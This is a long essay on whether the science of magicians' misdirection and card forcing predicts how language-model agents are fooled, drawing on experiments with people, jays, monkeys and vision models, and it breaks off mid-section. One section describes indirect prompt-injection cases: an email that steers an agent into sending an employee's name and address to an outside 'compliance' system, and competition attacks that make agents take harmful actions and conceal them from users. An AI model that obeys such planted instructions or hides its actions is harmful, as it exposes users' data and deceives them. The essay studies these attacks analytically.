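# Can the science of magicians' misdirection predict how language model agents are fooled?

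## Misdirection, card forcing and language model agents

Magicians use misdirection to lead spectators away from the cause of what they see. A coin seems to vanish from a closed hand, and nobody notices, remembers or works out that it never left the other hand. In card forcing, a related skill, the magician fans a deck and invites a volunteer to take any card, and the volunteer feels free but takes the one the magician had in mind. Performers have written about both skills for centuries, mostly trick by trick and mostly for each other. Few psychologists studied magic until recently. In *Magic and cognition*, De Lucas and Duñabeitia (2026) counted 55 empirical studies that used magic to investigate human cognition, the earliest from 1995 and a large share from 2010 onward.

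Language model agents are software systems that read web pages, emails and files, then act on what they read by clicking, writing code or sending messages. Some of their failures resemble those of a magician's audience. A sentence in an email can turn an agent away from its user's task, and a bright pop-up can attract its clicks. The resemblance is easy to overrate, because psychologists tested the principles of magic on people, who have eyes, imperfect memories and often a strong urge to work out the trick. It is therefore an open question whether someone who knows the science of magic could predict when an agent will fail, or could only name failures that engineers had already found.

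### Three ways to hide a method

Magicians distinguish the effect, which is what the audience experiences, from the method, the secret technique behind it. Misdirection is more than distraction because it guides people towards the effect as well as away from the method. Kuhn, Kingori and Peeters Grietens, in *Misdirection*, give the example of an assistant who rides a unicycle across the stage. The audience would miss the magician sneaking a rabbit into the hat, but they would miss the rabbit coming out too. Crude distraction also fails if spectators realise that something pulled their attention away, because they then blame their own lapse and the event stops seeming impossible.

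Older classifications of misdirection were mostly based on what the performer does. The magic scholars Peter Lamont and Richard Wiseman separated physical misdirection, which controls where and when people look, from psychological misdirection, which lowers their suspicion. *Extended Goal Recognition*, an artificial intelligence paper, uses the same distinction. *A psychologically-based taxonomy of misdirection* (Kuhn, Caffaratti and colleagues, 2014) starts with the spectator instead. To discover how a trick works, a spectator has to perceive the relevant event, remember it and reason from it to an explanation. A failure at any of these steps prevents the discovery, so the taxonomy's three main branches are perception, memory and reasoning.

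The perception branch covers events that the spectator never registers. Most of its techniques work on attention, which Kuhn and colleagues divide into focus, timing and resources. Focus is what a person attends to. A flash of light, a loud noise or the magician's glance can draw it, and the person's own expectations can direct it. The stage magician Blackstone had a technician chase a duck that had escaped from a box, and while the audience watched the chase, somebody else removed the remaining ducks. Timing is when a person attends. A magician who pretends to eat a lighter gets rid of it before the "eating" begins, when nobody thinks the trick has started. Resources are how much attention a person has to spare. A spectator busy counting the face cards as they land on the table has little left for the magician's other hand. Psychologists call the result inattentional blindness, the failure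 to notice or report something in plain view while occupied with another task.

Other perceptual methods work without manipulating attention. In masking, something covers the event, as when the magician turns to one side and his body hides the hand that enters his pocket. In grouping, the visual system puts the scene together wrongly. For example, the ropes that hold up a levitating assistant blend into the background, so nobody sees them as separate objects. People have some deliberate control over their attention, so a spectator who watches more carefully may defeat an attentional trick, but this does much less against good camouflage.

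If the spectator did see the crucial event, the memory branch covers two ways to hide it, forgetting and misremembering. To encourage forgetting, a mind reader has a volunteer write a word quickly on a dull scrap of paper, treats the paper as incidental, and lets time pass. The audience may then not recall that anyone wrote anything down. Delay, clutter and a lack of distinctive features all make forgetting more likely. To encourage misremembering, a magician who shuffled the cards says, while summing up the trick so far, that the volunteer shuffled them. Memory rebuilds events from fragments, and the remark can become one of those fragments.

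Even a spectator who remembers a trick accurately can draw the wrong conclusion from it. The reasoning branch includes ruses, feigned actions and spectators' own wrong assumptions. A ruse supplies an innocent reason for a suspicious act, such as reaching into a pocket to fetch "magic dust" while leaving a coin there. The French Drop is a feigned action in which the magician appears to pass a coin from one hand to the other but keeps it where it was. Most people wrongly assume that a trick has one planned ending, so a magician who has prepared a separate prediction for each of the numbers one to four can show only the matching one and seem to have foreseen the choice. Kuhn and colleagues concede that this branch is looser than the other two, because psychologists know less about reasoning than about perception.

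Lamont (2015), in *Problems with the mapping of magic tricks*, argued that such a scheme explains very little. His main target was a wider plan to catalogue all of magic. He described a trick in which a spectator names a card and the magician pulls it from a pocket. Its category depends on what the magician says. If he says that the card travelled to the pocket, the trick is a transposition, and if he says that he foresaw the choice, it is a prediction. Lamont thought the misdirection taxonomy was just one more arrangement of "remarkably fuzzy concepts", and that psychologists could go on using magic to study perception, memory and reasoning without it.

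The taxonomy itself gives his argument some support. It lists "confusion" in three places: as a way to pull focus from the magician, as a drain on attentional resources, and as a cause of forgetting. Kuhn and colleagues treat such cases as compounds and break them into their parts. That works when an experiment has separated the parts, but without one, a confused spectator fits any of the three headings equally well. Kuhn, Kingori and Peeters Grietens later acknowledged two further gaps. The taxonomy does not explain how a spectator's prior knowledge changes the strength of a principle, and it explains little about how principles interact, although magicians nearly always combine several. They saw more promise in a mathematical model by Grassi and Bartels, untested when they wrote, which measures surprise as the gap between what a spectator expects and what they perceive.

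### Forcing a choice

Kuhn and colleagues left forcing, which they said does not involve misdirection, out of the 2014 taxonomy. In 2020 two of them, Rensink and Kuhn, joined Alice Pailhès to classify it separately. *A Psychologically Based Taxonomy of Magicians' Forcing Techniques* sets two conditions for a successful force. The technique must significantly affect either the spectator's decision or its outcome, and the spectator must feel free in choosing and in control of the outcome. A marked deck is not a force, because it reveals which card the spectator took without affecting the choice. A volunteer who takes the ace because the magician quietly asked her to has not been forced either, because she knows her choice was not free and only the rest of the audience is deceived.

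A decision force changes which option the person picks. Some decision forces exploit a bias. The magician can prime an answer with words and gestures, or rely on a habit that most people share. According to *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, Alfred Binet observed in 1894 that people who face three objects in a row mostly choose the middle one. The magician can also raise a card's salience, meaning how much it stands out, by showing more of its face than of the others. Or he can provoke reactance, the urge to resist pressure, so that a spectator determined to avoid the obvious card takes the one the magician wanted. Other decision forces restrict the options without the person noticing. The magician can ask for a number "between one and ten", which leaves only eight options, or time a movement of the deck to put a particular card under the spectator's fingers as they reach for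 one.

An outcome force leaves the pick alone and makes the result the same whatever the person picks. Pailhès and colleagues sort these by the error that hides the arrangement:

- *Perception.* The magician secretly swaps the chosen card for another, or handles the deck so fast that the spectator loses track of which card came from where.
- *Memory.* In the Criss-Cross force the spectator cuts the deck, the magician lays one half across the other, and the spectator ends up with what was the top card all along, remembering it as the card at the cut.
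- *Reasoning.* The spectator misses an ambiguity, a piece of arithmetic or a false premise, such as the belief that the 52 cards in the deck are all different.

*Would you be impressed* describes a trick that relies on an ambiguous question. The magician asks, "Which color is safe, red or black?" If the spectator says red, the magician takes "safe" to mean safe from the discard pile and keeps the red cards in play. If the spectator says black, the magician takes it to mean safe from selection and discards the black cards, so the red cards stay in play either way. In an arithmetical trick, the spectator thinks of a number n, doubles it, adds 10, halves the result and subtracts the original number. The answer is (2n + 10)/2 − n, which equals 5 for every n.

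A decision force makes people's picks cluster around the target card, while an outcome force leaves their picks as scattered as they would otherwise be but gives everyone the same card. An experimenter who records only the final card cannot tell which force was used. Magicians don't always know why a force works, either. Many credit the Criss-Cross force to the distracting question the performer asks halfway through, but Pailhès and Kuhn found that the question was not critical. People seemed to misremember an odd cutting procedure as the familiar one.

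Misdirection aims to keep the spectator from noticing, recalling or inferring the method, while forcing aims to make the spectator do or end up with a particular thing. Magicians routinely use them together, and Pailhès and colleagues remark that a force that works by salience is essentially attentional misdirection. But the difference matters for measurement, because misdirection is scored by how often spectators miss the method, and forcing by how often they do or end up with what the magician intended.

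### How agents work and how attackers redirect them

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce the next piece of text. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

1. The model reads its context, which holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the record of everything so far.
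2. It produces either a final answer or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that asks for an action such as opening an inbox or running a command.
3. Ordinary software carries out the call.
4. The software adds the result to the context, and the model reads the whole thing again.

The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once, counted in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. When a long task exceeds this limit, a model often summarises the record and the agent continues from the summary. The agent's "memory" of its earlier steps may therefore be a short text that keeps some details and loses others.

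Everything in the context window reaches the model as text, whether it comes from the user, the developer or a stranger's web page. Prompt injection exploits this. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes it as an attack in which a third party misleads the model by placing malicious instructions in the conversation. Security researchers distinguish two forms, which *AgentVisor* (2026) defines by where the malicious text enters. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and puts the text in the request to override the developer's rules. In indirect injection, the user is innocent, and the attacker plants the text in an email, a web page or another source that the agent will read while working. Of the two, indirect injection is the one that resembles magic, because it deceives someone other than the person giving the orders.

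OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an example that outside researchers had reported the year before. A user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails for information about a new employee process. One email was written to look like a friendly follow-up on restructuring materials. Among ordinary action items, it said that the assistant had full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles and should submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked half the time in testing. The agent's loop ran as usual. The agent opened the inbox, the email's text entered the context, and the next tool call followed the email's instructions.

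Like a card force, an attack of this kind must get the target to perform a particular act. Very often it also needs misdirection, since a user who noticed the attack would stop it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition whose rules included both requirements. In a typical scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and a spoofed marketing message instructs the agent to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges. A program checked that the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a second judge scored whether the final reply gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent did what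 the attacker wanted, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. Participants could also read the conversation before writing their attacks, which real attackers seldom can, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the figures as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

The competition also shows that the analogy is unclear about who the spectator is. In an injection, it could be the agent, which performs the act, or the user, who reads the reply. If the planted text orders the agent to do something and keep quiet about it, the agent is like a volunteer whom the magician has secretly told which card to take. Pailhès and colleagues would not count that as a force, because only the user is under an illusion. The restructuring email is closer to a force because it had to fool the agent, by disguising a stranger's order as a routine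 part of the job. The condition that the target feels free is harder to apply to agents. There is no agreed way to measure such a feeling in a language model, and the nearest thing an experimenter can observe is whether the agent's own account of its action mentions the influence.

### Two meanings of attention

Since so much of misdirection works on attention, and since language models contain a component that engineers call attention, it is tempting to conclude that the tricks must carry over. The component is a piece of arithmetic. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) gives the formula for it in the transformer, the design behind today's language models:

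Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query entry by entry with the key of each token and adds up the products to get a score. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in the query. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted average of the values. Dividing by √d keeps long queries from producing such large scores that one token takes nearly all the weight early in training, which would make learning difficult. In a model that writes text, a mask also blocks each token from reading the tokens after it (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

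In this example, the tokens are "pay", "this" and "invoice", and the model is updating the third. The query for "invoice" is (1, 1, 1, 1), so d is 4 and √d is 2. The keys and values are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Token | Key | Score | Score / 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| this | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 1) |
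| invoice | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The weights are e² ≈ 7.39, e⁰ = 1 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, each divided by their sum of about 11.11. The output is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 1), or about (0.91, 0.33), with "Pay" contributing most.

A transformer computes this weighted sum many times, in parallel units and successive layers, each with its own weights. A large weight means only that one token's value made up much of one average, and nothing in the sum corresponds to noticing. A model has to read a malicious instruction in order to refuse it, so large weights on that instruction are compatible with either obeying or refusing. The weights compete because they sum to one, which slightly resembles a limited resource. But a spectator who was watching the duck cannot go back and watch the box, whereas the model computes new weights for every new token, over text that is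 still in the window.

The review *From Cognition to Computation* (2024) finds that human and transformer attention differ in their capacity limits, their pathways and the role of intention. Another review, *From generative AI to the brain* (2025), adds that neuroscientists study attention in early brain regions separately from the control signals that direct it, whereas machine learning has no such separation. Kuhn and colleagues also admit that psychologists are unsure how many attentional processes humans have, which makes the comparison less certain.

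Engineers also blur the two senses. Anthropic writes that models have an "attention budget", much as humans have limited working memory, and that each new token uses up some of it. Engineers have observed that a model recalls what is in its context window less accurately as the number of tokens grows, which they call context rot. Anthropic attributes this to the n² pairs of tokens a model must relate in a text of n tokens, and to training data containing more short texts than long ones. Neither has much to do with human memory. The observation is still useful for comparing agents with spectators because it concerns behaviour, measured by lengthening the text and counting the errors.

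### Prediction and labelling

OpenAI reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into handing over money, access or secrets. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the company's comparison with scams misleading. Resemblance can't settle this dispute, because any two acts of deception have something in common. A better question is whether what makes people easier to fool also makes agents easier to fool.

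A principle of magic must meet two conditions before it can be credited with a result about agents. First, someone who knows the principle but not the result should be able to name a variable that changes the failure rate and say in which direction. The principle then predicts failures, rather than only helping to sort those already on record. The taxonomy of misdirection is older than today's agents, but that doesn't guarantee that it predicts their failures, because a reader who picks a branch after seeing the data can nearly always find one that fits.

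If an agent misses a warning on a crowded web page, "confusion" describes the failure but rules out nothing. The three versions of confusion can be tested against each other only by changing the page or the task. If the clutter captured the agent's focus, less conspicuous clutter should help. If the task used up the agent's resources, an easier task should help even with the same clutter. If the agent took in the warning but later lost it, it should do better when the question comes right after the warning.

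The second requirement is that the principle should do better than a simpler explanation. Magicians put time between method and effect because spectators forget. Similarly, an agent will probably make more mistakes about an event when more text separates the event from the question. But context rot would lead us to expect the same result, so finding it would not be evidence for the principle. Magicians' lore on misremembering supports a more specific prediction, that a false recap should push errors towards the false version. An agent that has just read "you shuffled the cards" should say that it shuffled them more often than an agent that has read an equally long but irrelevant remark. Context rot wouldn't explain this difference, but a general tendency to accept the most recent statement would. To rule that out, an experimenter would need another condition in which the same false statement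 comes before the event instead of after it.

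## Magic tricks tested on people, animals and vision models

If the principles of magic can't predict which people a trick will fool, there is little reason to expect them to do so for software. Magicians seem well placed to make such predictions because they have tried their methods on many audiences. Some scientists have claimed that magicians can understand spectators better than psychologists do. Kuhn, Pailhes and Cole (2025) call this the insight hypothesis in *Expertise in magicians*. They tested it by surveying 197 magicians, who had performed for an average of 26.5 years.

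### What magicians know about their own tricks

Most of the magicians judged their performances by watching how the audience reacted, and very few used questionnaires or focus groups. A performer can learn from these reactions whether a trick worked, but much less about why.

Magicians predict the success of some tricks better than others. In a placement force, the magician puts a card where people are likely to reach for it. Kuhn and colleagues describe earlier research in which magicians predicted this force's success rate very well, probably because they had seen for themselves how often it works.

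Magicians misjudged what makes the Criss-Cross force work. In this force, the spectator mistakes the original top card for the card at the cut. Pailhès and Kuhn asked 91 magicians to rate eight factors in its success, and the magicians gave the highest ratings to the misdirection halfway through and the delay before the spectator takes the card. Neither made any difference in the experiments. A magician who always pauses at this point never sees what happens without the pause, and so can't learn from years of successful performances that it makes no difference.

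For anyone hoping to apply magic to agents, the mistake about causes matters more than the accurate success rate. A correctly identified cause might carry over to a different kind of observer even if a success rate measured on people doesn't.

The survey also asked the magicians to forecast reactions to a trick in which a spectator thinks of a number and the performer reads her mind. They predicted how impressed she would be, from 0 to 100, if she had to choose a number from 1 to 4, from 1 to 10, and so on up to no limit at all. They expected the ratings to climb steeply as a lucky guess became less likely. But Kuhn had already shown people videos of the trick, and the range of numbers had made almost no difference to their ratings. The magicians underestimated the ratings for the 1–4 and 1–10 versions and overestimated them for every version that went beyond 100. Kuhn and colleagues think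 the magicians misjudged the spectators, who had a method other than luck in mind and so were no more impressed when a lucky guess became less likely.

Magicians know some things about their audiences. They estimated fairly accurately how familiar 87 non-magicians would be with various secret methods. They were wrong only about invisible thread and memorised cards, and the two groups may have understood "memorised cards" differently. Magicians' rule against repeating a trick for the same audience holds for some methods but not all. However, Kuhn and colleagues reject the idea that magicians have any special insight into cognition.

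### The case against the science of magic

In *Visual Cognition and the Science of Magic*, Cole and Millett (2023) had already made the harsher argument that researchers credit magicians with insight they don't have and exaggerate what magic tricks can teach psychologists. They point out that magicians are entertainers who keep secrets, and that some now claim to use subtle psychology when the real method is a hidden compartment. Others sincerely believe in techniques that do nothing, because people tend to overestimate their control over events.

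Six of their eight experiments tested advice about the French Drop, the fake transfer in which the coin secretly falls into the palm of the hand that held it. The advice in a classic manual is to keep looking at the hand that supposedly took the coin. Magicians also believe that moving this hand draws attention away from the coin. The American magician Teller added that a hand holding a coin looks tense, so the performer should tense the empty hand too. In each experiment, 96 people watched one of two short videos and then chose the hand they thought held the coin. The table shows how many viewers the trick fooled, out of 48 for each video.

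| Advice, and the alternative shown to the other group | Fooled with the advice | Fooled without it |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the empty hand (alternative: head hidden) | 9 | 9 |
| Look at the empty hand (alternative: look at the coin hand) | 12 | 14 |
| Move only the empty hand (alternative: move both equally) | 11 | 9 |
| Move only the empty hand (alternative: move only the coin hand) | 13 | 12 |
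| Tense the empty hand, then open it (alternative: no tension) | 3 | 9 |
| Tense the empty hand, keep it closed (alternative: no tension) | 11 | 13 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Adding up the columns gives 59 of 288 viewers fooled with the advice (20%) and 66 of 288 without it (23%).

The other two experiments tested an idea associated with the British illusionist Derren Brown, that a word containing the syllable "king" will nudge people towards choosing a king. In the larger one, 600 people read an instruction either to "start thinking" of a high card or to "choose" one, and then picked from the tens, jacks, queens, kings and aces. Kings made up 21% of the choices with the hidden syllable and 19% without it, compared with the 20% expected from random picking.

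Cole and Millett calculated that, across all eight experiments, the data favoured "no insight" over "insight" by almost seven to one. However, their French Drop fooled only 21% of viewers in the first five experiments, when guessing would have led half of them to choose the wrong hand. Cole and Millett had worried that the trick would fool nearly everybody and leave no room for differences, so they had the magician hold the coin hand palm up and the empty hand palm down to make viewers less sure. The illusion turned out weaker than they had expected. They suggest that opening the empty hand at the end of each video may also have weakened it. A magician could fairly object that the trick isn't meant to work once viewers have seen that the hand is empty. Keeping the hand closed in the sixth experiment raised the number of people fooled from 12 to 24 out of 96, which is still only a quarter.

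The groups were also small, with 48 people watching each video, so a single experiment could easily miss a real difference of ten percentage points. The combined figures are more convincing. Their margin of error is roughly seven points, so the advice is unlikely to have a large benefit, at least in a performance as weak as this one.

The card experiments support a narrower conclusion than Cole and Millett draw from them. Pailhès and Kuhn had earlier reported that another of Brown's techniques, which uses a performer's words and gestures, made people more likely to think of the three of diamonds. Cole and Millett regard that result as a false positive, but the failure of a hidden syllable is weak evidence about a set of gestures. Their better argument is that Brown has proposed dozens of such techniques, and a psychologist can't tell in advance which are real.

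Kuhn, who helped to found the science of magic, now agrees with Cole that magicians have no special insight. In a joint paper, they still defend the study of magic, arguing that magicians have invented effective ways to manipulate perception and behaviour, whether or not they understand them. Experiments have also supported some of magicians' tips. The stage pickpocket Apollo Robbins suggested that a curved hand movement draws the eyes away from a hidden object better than a straight one, and eye-tracking experiments supported this for the French Drop. Cole and Millett accept that magicians steer attention during a trick but deny that this is why the trick works.

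In their view, the French Drop fools people because one hand hides the coin as it falls. Somebody looking at the right spot would still miss it, so where people direct their attention makes no difference. They contrast it with a trick in which a magician drops a cigarette in full view. Most people miss it the first time, and far more notice it when they watch again.

This leaves three explanations of the French Drop. Magicians credit attention, and Cole and Millett credit concealment. The 2014 taxonomy of misdirection lists the trick under reasoning, because the spectator wrongly assumes that a feigned grab was a real one. If attention were the main cause, the magician's gaze should matter, but it didn't in Cole and Millett's videos. Concealment alone should fool any observer with the same view of the hands, whereas an assumption should fool only an observer who makes it. Practically everyone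 knows how a hand picks up a coin, so experiments on people can hardly separate these two explanations, but experiments on animals can.

### Observers without hands or thumbs

Elias Garcia-Pelegrin, a psychologist and professional magician, performed three sleights for six Eurasian jays at Cambridge, using a worm instead of a coin. Each bird could eat the worm if it picked the hand holding it. The sleights were the French Drop, palming (hiding the object in a hand that seems to be empty) and the fast pass (throwing the object from one hand to the other too quickly for people to see).

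According to *Exploring the perceptual inabilities of Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) using magic effects*, the fast pass misled the jays, but the French Drop and palming did not. Luntz (2021), in *Can You Beat A Bird At Spotting A Magic Trick?*, gives the figures. The jays chose the correct hand 70% of the time in the French Drop, 60% in palming and 26% in the fast pass. Eighty people who watched the same sleights on video were right 13% to 27% of the time, depending on the trick. This French Drop therefore fooled people about three-quarters of the time or more, compared with about a fifth for Cole and Millett's version. The quality of the performance apparently matters much more than anything in their table.

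The jays' 60 per cent success rate is close to guessing, and they also made many mistakes in comparison trials in which people were almost perfect. The evidence that palming failed to mislead the jays is stronger than the evidence that they knew where the worm was.

One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation that palming and the French Drop rely on what an observer expects hands to do, and jays have no hands. The fast pass relies only on speed. Garcia-Pelegrin had still expected it to fail, because birds see fast movements better than people do. Scientific American's *How Magic Tricks Help Us Understand Animal Minds* suggests why it worked. People lose sight of the object while their eyes jump from one point to another. On video, a jay named Homer looked at the worm with one eye, then turned his head to watch the moving hands with both, and seems to have seen nothing for a moment in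 between. If that is right, people and jays make the same error for different reasons, which can't be seen from the error rate alone.

Jays do have expectations about other things. In another experiment, the psychologist Alex Schnell appeared to drop a worm into a cup that secretly held a piece of cheese. A jay named Jaylo tipped over the cup and found the cheese. She had evidently expected the worm, because she checked for it again and left without eating, although she would normally accept cheese.

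It is less obvious why the jays lacked this expectation about hands. *Development of cognition in corvids*, a review, notes that even birds with long experience of being hand-fed don't fall for the French Drop, so watching hands may not be enough to create it. Nicola Clayton, who runs the Cambridge laboratory, suspected that an observer has to be able to make a similar movement itself to be fooled, and her group tested this on monkeys.

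*Manual action expectation and biomechanical ability in three species* (Garcia-Pelegrin, Miller and colleagues) compared eight capuchins, eight squirrel monkeys and eight marmosets. A capuchin can bring its thumb and finger together to pinch an object, as a person does. A squirrel monkey can press its thumb only against the side of a finger. A marmoset's thumb lines up with its other digits and can't oppose them. This difference matters for the French Drop because the magician's fingers hide his thumb, and the audience assumes the thumb has gripped the coin.

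Before the tests, each monkey learned to choose between two closed fists and to follow food that visibly moved from one hand to the other. It then saw four kinds of performance, twice each: the French Drop, a new sleight called the Power drop, and a real transfer to match each sleight. In the Power drop, the magician pretends to grab the food with his whole hand, a movement that all three species can make. The University of Cambridge's *Not all monkeys are fooled by magic* gives the percentages for the French Drop, and the manuscript describes the other results.

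| Species | French Drop | Real transfer, same movement | Power drop | Real transfer, whole hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel monkeys | 93% wrong | mostly right | mostly wrong | mostly right |
| Capuchins | 81% wrong | mostly right | mostly wrong | mostly right |
| Marmosets | 6% wrong | mostly wrong | mostly wrong | mostly right |

With eight animals and two trials each, these percentages correspond to 15, 13 and 1 wrong choices out of 16.

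The marmosets resisted the French Drop because they didn't understand the pinch it imitates, not because they saw through the trick. They chose the hand that first held the marshmallow, even when the magician really had moved the marshmallow with a pinch. Their errors on this real transfer were just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The Power drop, which feigns a whole-hand grab, did mislead them, so they weren't simply inattentive or always choosing the starting hand.

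These results count against concealment as a full explanation. The magician's hand hid the food from all three species, yet the French Drop fooled only two of them. Cole and Millett are probably right that the trick would fail if the audience could see the coin fall, but the observer also has to mistake the hand's movement for a grab.

It is less certain whether the observer must be able to make the movement itself. Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues had predicted that the French Drop would fool only the capuchins, because neither squirrel monkeys nor marmosets can pinch, but it fooled the squirrel monkeys most. The researchers then proposed that a rough ability to make the movement is enough. This is plausible, but they adjusted the idea to fit the data, so it needs to be tested on a new species. They also considered whether the monkeys that fell for the trick had simply seen more of human hands.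 This seems unlikely, because people regularly handled and hand-fed the marmosets, while the others lived in zoos that discourage handling. Other differences between the marmosets' laboratory colony and the zoos could still matter. The study also tested only eight animals per species, and one magician, who knew the hypothesis, performed every trial. Independent coders reviewed his trials for inconsistencies. One coder flagged a single trial, and a further coder saw no problem with it.

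### A condition for fooling an observer

The results from the jays and monkeys suggest that a trick that exploits an expectation works only on observers who have that expectation. An observer can therefore escape a trick by knowing too little, as the marmosets did, but will then usually fail at the version without deception too.

The condition predicts something only if the experimenter can measure the expectation separately from the trick. Responses to real transfers provide that measurement. Someone who had seen only the monkeys' responses to real pinches and real whole-hand grabs could have forecast all six results for the feigned ones. If a monkey follows a real pinch, a false pinch should mislead it, and if it doesn't, the false one should fail. This works because a competent fake looks the same to the observer as a real transfer, so the observer will choose the same hand both times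 and be wrong about the fake. The forecast doesn't require a theory of why thumbs matter, or of how monkeys think, which makes the method promising for machines.

It covers sleights such as the French Drop, and perhaps the vanishing ball illusion, in which people see a throw that never took place, but it doesn't cover the fast pass, which is too fast for an observer to see whatever they expect. It also doesn't explain where an expectation comes from. Monkeys may partly understand hands through their own, but a vision model must learn about them another way, most likely from the many images of human hands in its training data. A model might therefore share expectations with people that a marmoset lacks, and nobody can know which ones without first testing the model on events that involve no trick.

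### Machines as spectators

In 2019, researchers made an early attempt to show magic to a machine. They trained DeepLabCut, a neural network for tracking objects in video, to follow coins while a professional magician made them appear and disappear. They taught the network to place a hidden coin where a human spectator would think it was, such as in the magician's left fist, and called the result an "artificial spectator". The network made mistakes on some tricks that a person would not have made, but it also wasn't fooled by some tricks that would have fooled a person.

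The work is now mainly of historical interest. The network got part of the human expectation directly from its training, so an error that matched a human one might only reflect that training. The mismatches are more informative because they show that a network trained to imitate a spectator's guesses about hidden coins did not automatically make the same mistakes as a spectator.

Vision-language models, which take in images or video along with text, are closer to today's agents. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, tested a range of them on 100 computer-generated videos. Half of the videos showed a ball under one of three identical cups, and the other half showed a card being turned face down. After five swaps, the models had to pick the final position of the ball or card.

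The swaps were slow, at two seconds each. Between consecutive frames, every object moved less than half the smallest distance between any two objects, so a viewer who matched each cup to the nearest cup in the next frame would never mix them up. Liu and Lee say people often do this kind of tracking without effort.

Every model tested scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's leading model, got 34%. Most models were nearly perfect when the cups didn't move, but a single swap lowered their scores substantially. These models were from early 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them.

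The models failed in different ways. Some just named a position, apparently at random. Others described the video too vaguely to follow the ball. Qwen3-VL reported that the cups moved as in a shell game and that the ball stayed under one of them, which was true but didn't identify the cup. Gemini 3 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash listed the swaps and reasoned correctly from the list, but they misidentified which cups had moved or included swaps that never happened.

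People can lose track of a cup too, especially if the shuffling is fast, but it would be surprising if someone lost it after one slow swap. Hardly anyone would make the strangest error in the experiment, which occurred in videos where the cups stayed still. When Liu and Lee asked where the ball was at the end, the two Gemini models often identified its starting position correctly and then reported a long series of swaps that hadn't happened. When asked where the ball was at the start, the models were nearly always right.

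Three cups, a ball and a question about the end of the video may have been enough to suggest a shell game, so the models described what usually happens in one. That would be an error of expectation, like falling for the French Drop. But in the French Drop the magician makes a false grab look real, whereas nothing in these videos looked like the swaps the models reported. Liu and Lee didn't test this explanation, but it would be easy to test by replacing the cups with objects that people don't normally shuffle.

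Older tests had missed this weakness. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the cup games in the Perception Test, a collection of real recordings. But in many of these clips the cups were transparent or looked different from each other, so a model could find the right one from a single frame. Liu and Lee removed those clips, along with any that had no swaps or a different number of cups, and the score fell to 31%. A magician's audience also uses shortcuts, such as looking for a chipped or coloured cup, but people can still track the cup's movement when those shortcuts are gone.

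Tracking is hard for these models partly because the answer depends on the order of the swaps. Suppose the ball starts on the left. If the left and middle cups change places and then the middle and right cups do, the ball ends up on the right. If the same two swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends up in the middle. Each swap is a permutation, a rearrangement of the positions, and the final arrangement is all of them applied in sequence:

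π = π_T ∘ … ∘ π_2 ∘ π_1

Liu and Lee proved that tracking five or more identical objects is complete for a class of problems called NC¹, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in that class. Unless it writes down intermediate steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which most theorists believe is smaller than NC¹. If they are right, no such transformer can track five objects through arbitrarily long shuffles without writing down intermediate steps. This doesn't explain why models failed with three cups and five swaps, a much easier problem. They seem to have failed mostly because they misread the video.

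Training on the right answers alone didn't help. Liu and Lee gave a small model 500 shell-game videos with the correct final positions, and after 60 passes its answers were still no better than guesses. Accuracy rose when a model recorded the ball's path before answering. Molmo2, an open model, could already list an object's coordinates every half second, but it didn't do so when asked only where the object ended up. Liu and Lee trained it on 300 written examples in which a list of coordinates came before the answer. The training took three minutes on one processor, used no videos, and raised the model's accuracy from near chance to 91%. The remaining errors tended to come from sudden jumps in the recorded path, where the model had confused one cup with another.

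This benchmark uses an honest shell game, which is the most important fact about it for the comparison with magic. A street hustler secretly removes the ball, and players lose because they correctly follow its cup and then choose it. The models that failed couldn't follow even the honest game, much like the marmosets watching a real pinch, so a hustler's sleight would not confuse them further. The retrained Molmo2 is a much better target. If someone secretly removed the ball halfway through the shuffle, the shared-expectation condition predicts that the model would name the cup it had been following, as a person would, while the original version's answers would stay scattered across all three cups.

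## Salient distractions: vanishing-object tricks and pop-up windows

People can miss an object in full view, and magicians depend on this whenever they drop or pocket something without hiding it. Computer-use agents, which operate a desktop or browser from screenshots, seem to have a similar weakness. When a window pops up, they click it instead of continuing their task.

Vanishing-object tricks and pop-up windows may both work because something conspicuous captures attention. If so, a larger, brighter or more unusual distraction should fool an agent more often. But an agent might instead click whatever seems to belong to its task, in which case a pop-up's wording should matter more than its looks.

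### The dropped cigarette

In 2005, Kuhn and another psychologist, Benjamin Tatler, tracked people's eye movements while Kuhn performed a trick in front of them. He put a cigarette in his mouth, picked up a lighter, and found that he had the cigarette the wrong way round. After turning it, he showed that the lighter had vanished. Then he snapped his fingers and showed that the cigarette had vanished too. He had dropped both into his lap.

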